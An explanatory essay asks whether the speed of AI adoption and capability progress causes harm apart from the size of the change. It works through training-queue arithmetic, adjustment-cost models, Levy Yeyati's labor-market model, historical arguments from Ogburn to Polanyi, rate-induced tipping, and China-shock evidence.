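# Does the Speed of AI Change Cause Harm, Apart from Its Size?

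## What does it mean to say that speed itself does harm?

To say that the speed of artificial intelligence (AI) change itself does harm is to say that a society which takes up AI over five years will suffer more than one which takes up the same amount over thirty, because people and institutions need time to adjust. Most discussion of how AI is changing jobs, laws, schools and computer security is about the size of the changes, such as how many jobs will go or how much AI systems will end up doing. If the claim about speed is true, slowing AI down could prevent harm even if the total change is the same in the end. Otherwise, a slowdown only postpones the harm, along with the benefits.

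AI companies now argue about this themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading developer, called for AI models to be improved more slowly. He had come to think that risk prevention needed time to keep up, as well as money.

### Three things called speed

The speed of AI can mean three things. Speed of capability progress is how quickly the best AI systems become able to do more, whether or not anyone uses them. Speed of adoption is how quickly people and firms start using a technology. The third is how quickly an AI system acts once it is running, as when Quartz, describing another of Amodei's essays, wrote of millions of systems "operating at machine speed". A program can do an hour of human work in a second without improving or spreading. The dispute over whether to slow AI down is mostly about capability progress and adoption.

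The speed at which AI capabilities improve is easy to confuse with the speed at which people adopt them. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI developers. This comparison starts with what the models could do and ends with how much they are used, and the companies using them are unusual adopters because they build the models.

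Elsewhere the gap between what AI can do and how people use it may be wide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the forecasting field, describes a disagreement over the speed of adoption. Those who expect rapid adoption point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, that competition pushes firms and governments to adopt AI, and that capable AI could help with its own installation. Those who expect slow adoption reply that sign-ups are the wrong measure, because a firm that wants to rebuild its operations around AI has to deal with regulators, legal liability, missing infrastructure and its own organization, however good the model is.

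Which speed matters depends on the harm. Job losses depend mainly on the speed of adoption, because a bookkeeper loses no work to a model that no firm uses. The speed of capability progress matters for cyberattacks, since a hospital's computers are in danger as soon as one attacker has a model good enough to find their flaws, even if hardly anyone else uses it.

### Holding the end state fixed

The size of a change is how much is different once the change is complete, for example the share of work tasks that machines end up doing. Big changes are often fast too, so when a big, fast change does a lot of damage, an observer can't tell whether size or speed caused it. A fixed-endpoint comparison separates the two by contrasting the harm done on a fast path and a slow path to the same final state. Any difference in harm comes from speed, while harm that is equal on both paths comes from the size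 of the change or its kind. For example, a tool for forging voices helps swindlers however gradually it spreads.

The comparison between a fast path and a slow one holds fixed the technology and the work it does. How people fare must be free to vary, because that is what the comparison measures. If the fast path leaves some workers poorer for life than the slow one would, that counts as a harm of speed.

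Suppose AI displaces a thousand workers, each of whom needs retraining before finding another job, and 100 training places open each year. If 100 workers lose their jobs each year for ten years, nobody waits for training. If instead 500 lose their jobs in each of the first two years, 400 people are waiting once the first year's places are filled, and 800 once the second year's are. The queue then shrinks by 100 a year and clears in year ten. Adding up the people waiting in each year gives 4,000 person-years of waiting, an average of four years per worker. The number of jobs lost and the training needed are the same in both cases, so the waiting is due to the speed of the losses.

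Other speeds are easy to work out in the same way:

| Job losses spread over | Longest queue | Total waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 workers | 0 person-years | 0 years |
| 5 years | 500 workers | 2,500 person-years | 2.5 years |
| 2 years | 800 workers | 4,000 person-years | 4 years |
| 1 year | 900 workers | 4,500 person-years | 4.5 years |

The average wait is half the difference between the ten years that the training scheme needs and the number of years over which the job losses fall. Slowing the losses doesn't always help. Stretching them over twenty years instead of ten spares nobody any waiting, because at ten years there is already no queue. Most of the harm comes from the first increases in speed beyond that pace. Shortening the period from ten years to five adds 2,500 person-years of waiting, while shortening it from two years to one adds only 500.

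The result depends as much on the number of training places as on the number of job losses. With 500 places a year, the two-year path would produce no queue. The harm therefore depends on the speed of the change relative to the capacity to adjust, and a government could reduce it by slowing the change or expanding that capacity.

A fast change usually also arrives early, which is a different matter. Imagine that nothing happens for eight years and that the 500 yearly job losses then fall in years nine and ten. The queue has the same shape and costs the same 4,000 person-years, so the bunching does the damage here and the early date does not. (A late change may still be gentler, if workers see it coming and use the eight quiet years to retrain.)

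The arithmetic leaves out the benefits. On the fast path, everyone who gains from the new technology gains sooner, and those extra years of benefit might outweigh what workers lose while they wait. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) includes both the benefits and the losses in a formal model, in which some waiting workers also leave the labor force.

### Four ways speed could matter

Queues are only one way that speed causes harm. They form because retraining schemes, courts and software repair teams can handle only so many cases a year. Some losses also can't be undone, as when a worker gives up looking for a job after four years, or a town loses its young people for good. A technology that spreads quickly leaves too little time to learn what is wrong with it before everyone depends on it. In a contest, such as the one between burglars and locksmiths, faster change favors whichever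 side adopts new tools sooner.

Researchers give different explanations of how speed itself does harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast to scale up a technology whose dangers are uncertain, bases its main argument on learning. It adds that slower scaling gives people more time to prepare remedies, such as vaccines, legal rules or AI safety research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a case where AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress speeds itself up. Among the effects that speed would add, it lists higher transition costs, institutions that fall behind, and possibly a bigger risk from AI systems with the wrong aims. It says only that a rise in transition costs with speed "seems plausible".

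All of these routes to harm need something that stays slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 all fit into ten years. If every process ran ten times faster, including human thought, history would take the same course and nobody would notice. But if people still thought at their normal speed, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to take a much riskier course. The paper also describes an equivalent scenario in which technology changes at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

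MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that the faster century would pose distinctive problems, mostly because human decisions would struggle to keep up. They do not claim that it would be worse overall. How severe the problems are depends on how much of the adjustment AI can also speed up. In the queue example, an AI tutor might open more training places. MacAskill and Moorhouse think very capable AI advisers could also help a good deal with decisions, though human brains and institutional timetables would still set a limit.

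### Where the idea comes from

The worry is much older than AI. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn called his version of it "cultural lag". He argued that machines, buildings and other material things change first, and the laws and customs that fit them follow later, with a period of maladjustment in between. His main case was industrial accidents. Machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers, and for years they generally had to sue or settle to get money from their employers. Of the injured workers in Illinois who received compensation, only 53 percent had it within two years. American states eventually passed laws that made payment almost automatic. Ogburn pointed out that Germany had such a scheme in 1884, so the delay did not come from a lack of ideas. He blamed, among other things, state legislatures that met only every two years and the fact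 that most of the public did not work near dangerous machines.

But a lag alone does not show that speed does harm. Suppose every new machine spends 25 years under the wrong rules. Then a thousand machines spend 25,000 machine-years under the wrong rules, whether they all appear in one year or over fifty. Speed increases the total harm only if delays grow longer when many changes come at once, or if doubling the mismatch more than doubles the damage. Ogburn came close to this point at the end of his argument, where he warned that lags would "pile up" if material change kept accelerating, perhaps until a revolution swept them away together. He added that his analysis was too incomplete for a definite prediction.

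A lag is also hard to measure. In another of Ogburn's examples, American forestry policy, the end of the lag is fairly easy to date, since he could find no real conservation policy before 1904. But the lag starts when the country *should* have changed its policy, and Ogburn had to pick that date himself. He chose roughly the 1870s. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how scholars received Ogburn's idea, reports that critics attacked the idea for this kind of subjectivity and that many intellectuals kept using it anyway. The idea appealed partly because it let social scientists take sides while they appeared to be measuring something.

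The economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) applied this idea to the labor market during the Depression, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He defined technological unemployment as what happens when the discovery of ways to save labor outruns "the pace at which we can find new uses for labour", so it depends on the relative speed of the two. Keynes was optimistic and called it a temporary phase. He estimated that this and other maladjustments wasted no more than 7½ percent of national income, and he expected living standards in progressive countries to be four to eight times higher in a century.

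Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944) argues that the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself". Its example is enclosure in England, where landlords fenced off open fields and commons and often turned plowland into sheep pasture. From the 1490s to the 1640s the Crown fought the loss of villages that followed. Polanyi thought the laws against enclosure had a purpose that nineteenth-century historians missed when they called them futile. The laws didn't stop enclosure, but a law that fails to stop a change may still slow it. He accepted that enclosure was beneficial in the end, but he cared whether people who lost their land could find another living, for instance in the growing wool trade, before the loss ruined them. That depended on "the relative rates of change and adjustment", which is the comparison between 500 job losses and 100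 training places.

The historical evidence for this argument is weaker than its logic. Polanyi concedes that the laws never seem to have seriously obstructed enclosure. Landlords had their own servants sworn onto juries, and some escaped a penalty by plowing a single furrow across a pasture. Yet two pages later he says that England avoided grave damage only because the Crown slowed enclosure down. He gives no estimate of how fast it would have gone without the Crown's intervention. Some of the relief may also have come from a change in the kind of enclosure, whatever its speed. By Polanyi's own account, landlords by the seventeenth century were enclosing land for crops, which kept people in work, much more often than before.

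Polanyi and Ogburn also differed over the remedy. Polanyi admired rulers who held the change back, while Ogburn wanted laws and customs to adapt faster. In the queue example, Polanyi's approach would spread out the job losses, and Ogburn's would open more training places. Holding a change back also has drawbacks, and Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* complains that Polanyi's modern admirers often ignore them.

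Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) brought the argument to a mass readership and applied it to individuals rather than institutions. In the introduction, he wrote that research on change looked almost entirely at where change was taking people and hardly ever at "the speed of the journey". He believed that too much change in too short a time made people ill, a condition he called future shock. He also admitted there that nobody yet had an adequate theory of how people adapt.

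## Why can a fast change cost more than a slow one that ends in the same place?

Economists have a theory of adjustment costs, which is narrower than the theory of adaptation Toffler found missing. Adjustment costs are what a society loses in moving people, equipment or rules from an old arrangement to a new one. Whether a fast change costs more than a slow one depends on how these costs grow as more people have to move in the same year.

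### The shape of the cost

Suppose N workers must change jobs over T years, with equal numbers moving each year, and each year's moves cost (c/2)(N/T)², where c is a constant. Moving 200 workers in a year then costs four times as much as moving 100, so the cost per worker doubles. Economists call a cost that rises this way convex. The total over T years is cN²/(2T), so taking twice as long halves the cost.

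The answer changes if costs follow a different pattern. If each move costs the same however many people are moving, the total is the same at any speed. If the upheaval costs a fixed amount for every year it lasts, perhaps because a government has to run the old and new benefit systems side by side, a faster change costs less. The table compares all three patterns for a change that moves 1,000 workers. I set the constants so that each pattern gives a total cost of 500 worker-years of pay when the change takes ten years.

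| Shape of the yearly cost | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (rises with the square of the number moving) | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Proportional to the number moving | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Fixed for each year of upheaval | 500 | 250 | 100 |

A real transition may well combine these kinds of cost. If it has a fixed yearly cost F as well as the convex cost, the cheapest transition lasts N√(c/2F) years, which is ten years with the table's numbers, and a slower transition costs more, as a faster one does.

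The training queue in the previous section fits none of these shapes, because the total waiting time levels off as the change gets faster. Even if all 1,000 jobs disappeared on one day, the waiting would come to about 5,000 person-years. The cost in the convex formula has no upper limit. Under that formula, shortening the change from two years to one would add 2,500 worker-years of pay, compared with 500 person-years of waiting in the queue.

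The claim that speed does harm depends on whether losing a job costs each worker more when many others are losing theirs, which is an empirical question. Recessions offer some evidence that it does. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up the earnings men lost in the 20 years after a mass layoff, counting later years for less. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost an average of 1.4 years of their old earnings, compared with 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. These figures describe men under 50 who had held the job for at least three years, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*.

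A doubling of the loss per worker in recessions is consistent with a convex cost. But in a recession, there are more job seekers and employers are also hiring less. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* attributes the pattern to employers raising their hiring standards for skilled jobs in bad times, which pushes displaced workers into worse ones. If so, a burst of automation during a boom might do much less damage per worker than a burst of layoffs in a slump. The recession figures make convex costs plausible but don't show that congestion causes them.

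### A labor market with a queue

Levy Yeyati develops the queue into a full model in the November 2026 version of his paper. The model combines a path of adoption, a limit on how many people can return to work each year, and each worker's choice whether to keep trying.

Adoption follows an S-curve. The share of eventual automation that has already happened, a, grows at the rate κa(1 − a), which is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and slow again at the end. A higher κ (kappa) means faster adoption. In the main scenario, AI eventually takes over 35 percent of work tasks, and a tenth of that has already happened at the start. The yearly flow of displaced workers peaks at the halfway point, at 35 percent of the workforce times κ/4. That peak is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year when κ is 0.30 and 8.75 percent when κ is 1. Both paths eventually displace the same 31.5 percent of the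 workforce, but the slower one takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption and the faster one takes 4.4.

Displaced workers then enter a shared system that represents every route back to work, not just formal training. When the system is nearly empty, they get through it in nine or ten months on average. But it can complete only a limited number of cases a year. In the main scenario, that limit is 2.6 percent of the workforce, the peak flow on the slow path. If U is the number waiting and Z is the limit, completions per year are Z(1 − e^(−1.26U/Z)). Completions rise with the queue at first, at about 1.26U per year, then level off at Z as the queue grows. By this formula, a steady queue of 5 percent of the workforce means an average wait of about two years, and a queue of 10 percent means nearly four.

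Crowding also harms workers once they get through the queue, because they all look for jobs in the same parts of the economy. The faster they arrive, the lower the wages there.

Waiting workers occasionally get a chance to leave the labor force for good, for example through disability insurance or early retirement. They take it if they value it more than continuing to wait. A fast transition makes the wait longer and the wage at the end of it lower, so more of them leave.

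AI takes over exactly the same tasks on both paths, but 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force on the slow path and 26.0 percent on the fast one. As a share of the whole workforce, that is a rise from about 2.5 to 8.2 percent. Levy Yeyati set the workers' preferences so that the slow path would match American survey data, so the 8 percent is an input and only the rise to 26 percent is a result of the model.

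Levy Yeyati calculates a break-even gain, the smallest rise in labor productivity from full adoption at which the earlier benefits of the fast path would offset these losses. It is 7.2 percent for welfare and 12.0 percent for market output. These are one-time rises in the level of productivity, after subtracting the cost of the technology. About two thirds of the output figure comes from people who leave the labor force, and most of the rest from the extra time others spend waiting. The welfare figure is lower because it includes the value of free time for people outside the labor force, set at 58 percent of the earnings they give up.

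He compares the required gains with three outside estimates of AI's productivity gain, 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the highest passes the welfare test, and none passes the output test. He treats the estimates as illustrations because none measures quite the same gain as the model. Cutting the transition again, from 4.4 years to 2.2, raises the required gain to 11.0 percent for welfare and 17.5 percent for output, because it brings the benefits forward by only a couple of years and still lengthens the queue.

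### The cost to everyone else in line

A worker who joins a crowded queue slows down everyone else in it. Economists call this a congestion externality, and in the model, this is why firms left to themselves may adopt AI too quickly. At the peak of the slow path, one more displaced worker causes total losses worth 2.51 years of average earnings. That worker bears 1.22 years of the loss, and the others in the queue bear 1.29. The loss to others would be 0.31 years if the system could handle twice as many cases, and 1.85 years if it could handle half as many.

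Displacing the same worker five years after the peak would cost the others only 0.46 years of earnings, partly because the queue would be shorter by then and partly because the model discounts later losses. A firm that bears none of these losses has no reason to wait for the queue to shorten.

The effect of capacity on the cost of speed is less obvious. One might expect speed to do the most harm where there is the least help for displaced workers, but in the model the harm peaks in the middle:

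| Cases the system can handle each year (% of workforce) | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66 | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

Where capacity is very scarce, many displaced workers give up and leave even when the change is slow, so fewer remain for a faster change to push out. At a capacity of 1.31 percent, 24.4 percent of displaced workers leave on the slow path and 45.3 percent on the fast one. A country with hardly any capacity may therefore gain less from slowing down than one with a moderate amount, even though its displaced workers fare worse at either speed.

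### What the model measures and what it assumes

Several of the inputs come from data. The 8 percent exit rate is based on 1,425 displaced workers in a January 2024 US Census Bureau survey. The speed of an uncrowded system comes from a federal training program's records. Levy Yeyati bases the estimate of how readily people give up on research into the extension of unemployment benefits around the 2008 recession. Ten extra weeks of benefits lowered a long-term unemployed person's monthly chance of leaving the labor force by about half a percentage point, from 9.3 percent. The value of free time comes from an experiment in which job applicants chose between different hours and wages.

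Levy Yeyati assumes the conditions that make speed harmful. Nobody has measured how many displaced workers an economy can absorb in a year. The federal program trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 program year, while 2.6 percent of the American labor force is more than four million people, and nobody knows how much of that gap other routes could fill. Levy Yeyati also assumes, rather than estimates, that completions level off as the queue grows. If they always rose in proportion to the queue, the externality would be zero. He cites a randomized experiment by Bruno Crépon and colleagues in which help for some job seekers hurt others, but the harm came from competition for jobs rather than from waiting for a place in a program.

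So if someone doubts that the system clogs, the model can't show them that speed does harm. It can show how large the harm would be if the system does clog. The welfare break-even is fairly stable: a different formula for the queue gives 7.4 percent instead of 7.2, and letting capacity grow by 5 percent a year gives 6.5 percent. The output figure is less stable, ranging from 8.4 to 12.1 percent depending on how crowded the system was when the Census Bureau did its survey, which nobody knows.

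Two other assumptions matter more. Valuing free time at 30 percent of lost earnings raises the welfare break-even to 9.5 percent, and valuing it at 72 percent lowers it to 6.1 percent. The share of tasks that AI eventually takes over matters most. With the same capacity, the break-even falls to 3.8 percent if that share is 25 percent instead of 35, and rises to 9.9 percent if it is 45. Size and speed are therefore hard to separate, even in a model built to separate them, because a small change may never fill the queue even at a speed that could overwhelm it if the change were large.

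### From a best speed to a break-even gain

In the first draft of the paper, from February 2026, Levy Yeyati argued more boldly that there is a single best speed of adoption and that the market exceeds it. In his example, the best speed was 0.36 and the market's was 0.90, so the main part of the transition would take roughly 12 years at the best speed and 5 at the market's. He reasoned that the gains from speed run out, because AI can do only a fixed share of tasks however early it arrives, while the costs keep rising.

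The market speed was only an illustration, and the best speed depended heavily on how the draft weighted different kinds of harm. It counted a year of permanent exit from the labor force as five times as bad as a year of unemployment. According to the draft, if the two were equally bad, the best speed might be no different from the market's. Its list of calibration targets also includes choosing the weight on permanent exit to match the gap between the market speed and the best speed, which is circular because the weight is supposed to explain that gap.

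The draft also had no real cap on retraining. Each waiting worker got through the queue at the same rate however long it was, and crowding did harm only by discouraging people. The November version adds the cap and no longer gives a single best speed. Instead, it compares pairs of speeds and shows how large AI's benefits must be for the faster one to be better. An appendix shows that, for some sizes of benefit, at least one speed is better than both instant adoption and endless delay. But Levy Yeyati doesn't say what that speed is, and he declines to base policy on the result because capacity would change over such long periods.

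In the draft, workers who move into new jobs can end up with higher wages after a fast transition than after a slow one, because so many of their competitors have given up looking for work. In its example, wages in the jobs that absorb displaced workers are lower on the fast path for the first 33 years and higher after that, but the share of people in the labor force settles at 85 percent instead of 93. Someone studying real data who looked only at later wages could therefore wrongly conclude that speed had helped workers.

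The same speed may also do more harm in an older society. Levy Yeyati's April 2026 companion paper, *Too Old to Adjust*, splits displaced workers into young and old and assumes that the old get through retraining at 60 percent of the rate of the young. The best speed in the model drops from about 0.35 when three quarters of the displaced are young to about 0.24 when 35 percent are. Like February's, these exact speeds depend on chosen weights. The direction is easier to believe, because in the Census Bureau survey the exit rate was about 4 percent for displaced workers aged 20 to 34 and 18 percent for those aged 55 to 67.

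### Waiting for a new generation

If older workers can't or won't switch to the jobs that a new technology creates, employers have to wait for younger people to fill them. The length of a working life then limits how fast the workforce can adjust, and more training places may do little to speed this up.

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) uses census data on American men aged 16 to 64 to compare two technological transitions. In the decades after 1900, as electricity and assembly lines transformed manufacturing, employment grew quickly in the occupations most tied to manufacturing, and men over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger men. As computers and communications technology spread after 1980, pay in computer-intensive occupations rose during the first decade, but their share of employment didn't grow until after 2000, and then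 almost entirely through younger workers.

Pay in those occupations rose decades before employment did, which suggests that employers wanted more of these workers early on and couldn't get them. If computers had simply spread slowly, pay and employment would both have risen slowly. Adão and colleagues attribute the shortage to skills. The growing occupations of 1900 involved tasks much like those of other jobs at the time, while the growing occupations of 1980 did not. But they lacked good data on what jobs involved in 1900, so they had to assume that occupations differed from one another then in much the same way as in 1980. They also don't claim that skills explain the whole difference between the two periods.

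In their model, the technology arrives all at once, and what varies is how quickly workers move to it. The slow transition is worse, but "slow" describes the workers, so this result doesn't contradict the claim that rapid technological change causes harm. When no older worker can switch, people already working at the start can expect to miss about half of the eventual adjustment in their lifetimes. Giving older workers a moderate ability to switch cuts the welfare loss from the delay by about a third. The training queue results from the same mismatch between a sudden change and people who move slowly.

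In the model, new workers replace one in 36 workers each year, or 2.8 percent of the workforce. At that rate, about 13 percent of workers are new after five years and 57 percent after thirty. An AI transition could therefore fill most of its new jobs with people who had trained for them from the start if it took thirty years, but not if it took five. Adão and colleagues don't run this comparison, and they leave open whether AI will resemble the machines of 1900, which older workers could learn to use, or the computers of 1980. Their evidence is also more about the jobs that a technology expands than about what happens to the people whose jobs disappear.

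### When a little more speed breaks the system

In all these models a bit more speed does a bit more harm. Some systems can behave differently, keeping up with a change until it passes a critical speed and then failing completely. Mathematicians call this rate-induced tipping. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, developed the idea for climate science, and one of their examples needs only a single equation:

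dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here x is the state of the system, λ (lambda) is an outside condition that rises at a steady rate r, and μ (mu) is a fixed positive number. When λ is held fixed, x has a resting point at −λ − √μ and an edge at −λ + √μ. If x is pushed away from the resting point, it returns unless the push carries it past the edge, in which case it grows without limit. As λ rises, the resting point and the edge move together and stay the same distance apart. The system is as stable at the end of the change as at the beginning, so any harm must arise during the change.

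To see when it fails, let y = x + λ, which measures where the system is relative to its moving resting point and edge. Then dy/dt = y² − μ + r. If r is smaller than μ, y settles at −√(μ − r), so the system trails a little behind its resting point and can follow it forever. If r is larger than μ, the right-hand side is always positive, so y keeps growing until the system goes over the edge. The critical speed is μ for a system that starts at rest, and lower for one that starts nearer the edge.

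Take μ = 1 and let λ rise by 10 in total. At a rate of 0.75, the system keeps up with the change and settles when it ends. At a rate of 1.25, it passes the point of no return a little more than halfway through. Size also matters. If λ had risen by only 5 at the faster rate, the change would have ended in time for the system to recover, and a rise of less than 2 doesn't cause collapse at any speed.

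Ashwin and colleagues also found a critical speed in a simple model of the Earth's temperature. In each run, they moved the model's settings smoothly from the same starting values to the same final values, changing only the pace. At a pace of 0.18 per year, the temperature wobbled and returned to its stable path, but at 0.19 it kept moving away from that path.

These examples prove that speed alone can decide between recovery and collapse, even when the end state is harmless, but they aren't evidence that a labor market or a legal system has a critical speed. Ashwin and colleagues mention economics and the social sciences only as places where the idea might apply. To apply it, someone would have to find what pulls a society back to its resting point and how far it can be pushed before it no longer returns. Slower change isn't always safer in the mathematics, either. The paper also sketches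 a system that tips if conditions drift gradually through a dangerous range but survives if they cross it fast enough.

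## What did the China shock show about speed?

The China shock was the rapid rise of Chinese imports into the United States, mainly from the 1990s to about 2010, and economists have studied it in detail. China's share of the manufactured goods that Americans bought rose from 0.7 percent in 1991 to 2.0 percent in 2000 and 7.9 percent in 2007, according to Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) in *Places versus people*. The share grew almost six times as fast after 2000 as before. It then leveled off, which gave researchers more than a decade to see what happened to the affected workers and towns.

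### Comparing places

National figures can't show what the imports did, because too much else was happening to the American economy at the same time. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared places instead. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where the same people live and work. Then they gave each zone a share of the growth in Chinese imports, industry by industry, according to its share of the industry's jobs:

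exposure of zone i = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ

Here Lᵢⱼ is the zone's employment in industry j, Lⱼ is national employment in that industry, ΔMⱼ is the growth in the industry's imports from China, and Lᵢ is the zone's total employment. Suppose furniture imports rise by $1 billion, and a zone with 10,000 workers has 2 percent of the country's furniture jobs. Its exposure is $20 million divided by 10,000 workers, or $2,000 per worker.

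Imports also rise when Americans want more furniture, and that demand helps American furniture factories too. A plain comparison of imports and jobs would therefore understate the damage. To correct for this, Autor and colleagues predicted each zone's exposure from the growth of Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, and from the zone's mix of industries ten years earlier. If sales of Chinese furniture are growing fast in all of these countries, the cause is probably a change in China. In the plain comparison, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade goes with a loss of manufacturing jobs equal to 0.17 percent of the working-age population. With this correction, the loss is 0.60 percent.

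The method could still mislead if demand moved the same way in all the rich countries, or a new technology hurt the same industries in all of them. Autor and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they checked whether the places that later faced Chinese competition were already in decline. In the 1970s and 1980s, these places weren't losing manufacturing jobs significantly faster than others.

They also compared a zone that was more exposed than three quarters of zones between 2000 and 2007 with one that was less exposed than three quarters. The more exposed zone lost 4.5 percent more of its manufacturing jobs. The share of its people in work fell by 0.8 percentage points more, and its average weekly earnings fell by 0.8 percent more. Many people went onto disability benefits, which usually last until retirement or death. In exposed regions, the estimated rise in disability payments per person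 was more than thirty times the rise in payments from the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to trade.

### Jobs, workers and towns

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, estimated that direct competition from growing Chinese imports eliminated 560,000 US manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011. Including the effects on suppliers and customers raises the estimate to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy. A separate estimate from commuting zones, which also includes jobs lost at local businesses because laid-off workers spent less, is 2.4 million. Acemoglu and colleagues found no clear sign that other local industries took on displaced workers, although in theory they should have taken on some.

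Autor, Dorn and colleagues, in *Trade Adjustment* (2014), used Social Security records to follow individual workers from 1992 to 2007. They compared manufacturing workers in industries highly exposed to Chinese imports with similar workers in less exposed industries. The more exposed workers' total earnings over the period were lower by 46 percent of their initial annual pay. Low earners lost the most, often because they moved from one factory threatened by imports to another. High earners usually changed employers without losing much.

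The damage outlasted the surge in imports. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found lower employment and incomes in exposed places as late as 2019, although import competition had stopped growing in 2010. Brookings' summary of the paper, published under the same title (2021), adds that the effects kept getting worse until 2013.

But a town can recover even if the people who lost their jobs there don't. *Places versus people* separates the two by following both commuting zones and individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table compares a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an average zone. Job changes are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

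| Effect of higher exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.84 | −1.38 |
| Other jobs | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs | −0.32 | +2.11 |
| Share of working-age residents in work (percentage points) | −1.36 | −0.98 |

By 2019 the exposed zones had gained more jobs than other zones, but the share of their residents in work was still lower (with a wide margin of error). Both can be true because their working-age population had grown. Most of the new jobs were in low-paying service industries, and they went largely to immigrants and to young people who had been children in 2000.

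People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 did less well. Their employment rate was almost a percentage point lower in exposed zones by 2010, and about a third of a point lower by 2019. More of them had moved into other local work, and fewer had reached well-paid jobs. They had also become less likely to take a job in another part of the country, the opposite of what economists had expected.

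### Why the studies can't separate speed from size

In these studies, exposure builds up over the same years everywhere, so a zone that ended up with twice as many new imports also received them twice as fast on average. The estimates therefore can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of size. Nobody has observed what would have happened if Chinese imports had taken thirty years to reach the same level.

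*The China Syndrome* allows a crude check on whether speed mattered, because it gives separate estimates for two periods. In the typical commuting zone, exposure to Chinese imports grew by $890 per worker per decade in the 1990s and by $2,110 per worker per decade between 2000 and 2007. If faster import growth did more damage per dollar, the effect of each dollar should be larger in the second period. In a simple version of the analysis, each extra $1,000 per worker eliminated manufacturing jobs equal to 0.89 percent of the working-age population in the 1990s and 0.72 percent after 2000. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that speed increased the damage per dollar.

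This is weak evidence against the speed claim, though, because it measures how many factory jobs disappeared, not how much each displaced worker lost. In the training queue, speed did harm by increasing the loss per worker. Comparing the earnings lost per displaced worker in the two periods would be a better check, but an imperfect one, because the boom of the late 1990s would have made it easier to find new work.

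For the country as a whole, the China shock wasn't very fast. It eliminated 2.4 million jobs over twelve years, or 200,000 a year. Layoffs and business closures end about 30 million American jobs every year even outside recessions, according to *AI versus the China Shock*, a June 2026 analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, an American research group. The analysis argues that workers would have recovered more easily if the losses had been spread evenly across the country. Instead, the ten hardest-hit commuting zones had 5.8 times the average exposure. Few displaced workers moved away, so those in each town were in effect waiting for the same local jobs. The shock was both fast and large for those towns, but the concentration of the losses may have mattered more than their speed or size.

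The best argument that speed mattered rests on how manufacturing shrank. *Places versus people* attributes most of the long-run decline in exposed places to young people who never took factory jobs, rather than to older workers who left them. Such a decline requires fewer layoffs, but it can go only as fast as workers retire. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, American manufacturing employment fell from 17.1 million in 2000 to 13.9 million in 2007. That is about 2.9 percent a year, close to the 2.8 percent yearly turnover of workers in the model by Adão and colleagues. If the losses had fallen evenly and factories had hired nobody, retirement might have covered nearly all of them. But the losses fell on particular industries and often came as plant closures. By the Economic Innovation Group's measure, Chinese footwear imports grew between 1991 and 2007 by an amount equal to 77 percent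 of the American industry's output. Retirement would have accounted for more of the decline if the shock had been slower, but nobody has estimated how much more.

Some of the harm would have come at any speed. In 2000, 40 percent of manufacturing workers without a college degree were in the top third of American earners, compared with 23 percent of such workers in other industries. Even if a town loses these jobs over thirty years, its young people still have to look elsewhere for good pay. The damage that lasted until 2019 could be a lasting effect of the fast change, or just the result of having fewer good jobs.

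### What it would take to tell them apart

A proper test would compare two groups of similar places that ended up with the same imports in the same industries, one quickly and one slowly. Researchers would need to count the losses from the start of each shock until well after its end, because a slow shock looks gentler when it is only half finished. The difference in speed would also have to come from something unrelated to the places themselves. For instance, one government might lift its import quotas in one year while another lifts the same quotas over ten.

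The American data contain some variation in timing. Autor and colleagues picked out the quarter of zones where exposure accelerated most after 2000, to check that job losses didn't begin before the imports arrived. A researcher could use the same variation to study speed, but these zones also differed from the others in the total amount of imports they faced and the goods they made.

Economists have no slow shock to observe, but they can simulate one with a structural model. In such a model, workers decide whether to change jobs or move, and either change has a cost. After setting these costs, economists can run a version of history in which Chinese industry grows more slowly. (Lehr and Restrepo have used a model to calculate the best temporary tax on Chinese imports.) The estimated benefit of slower growth depends on what the model assumes about how people adjust.

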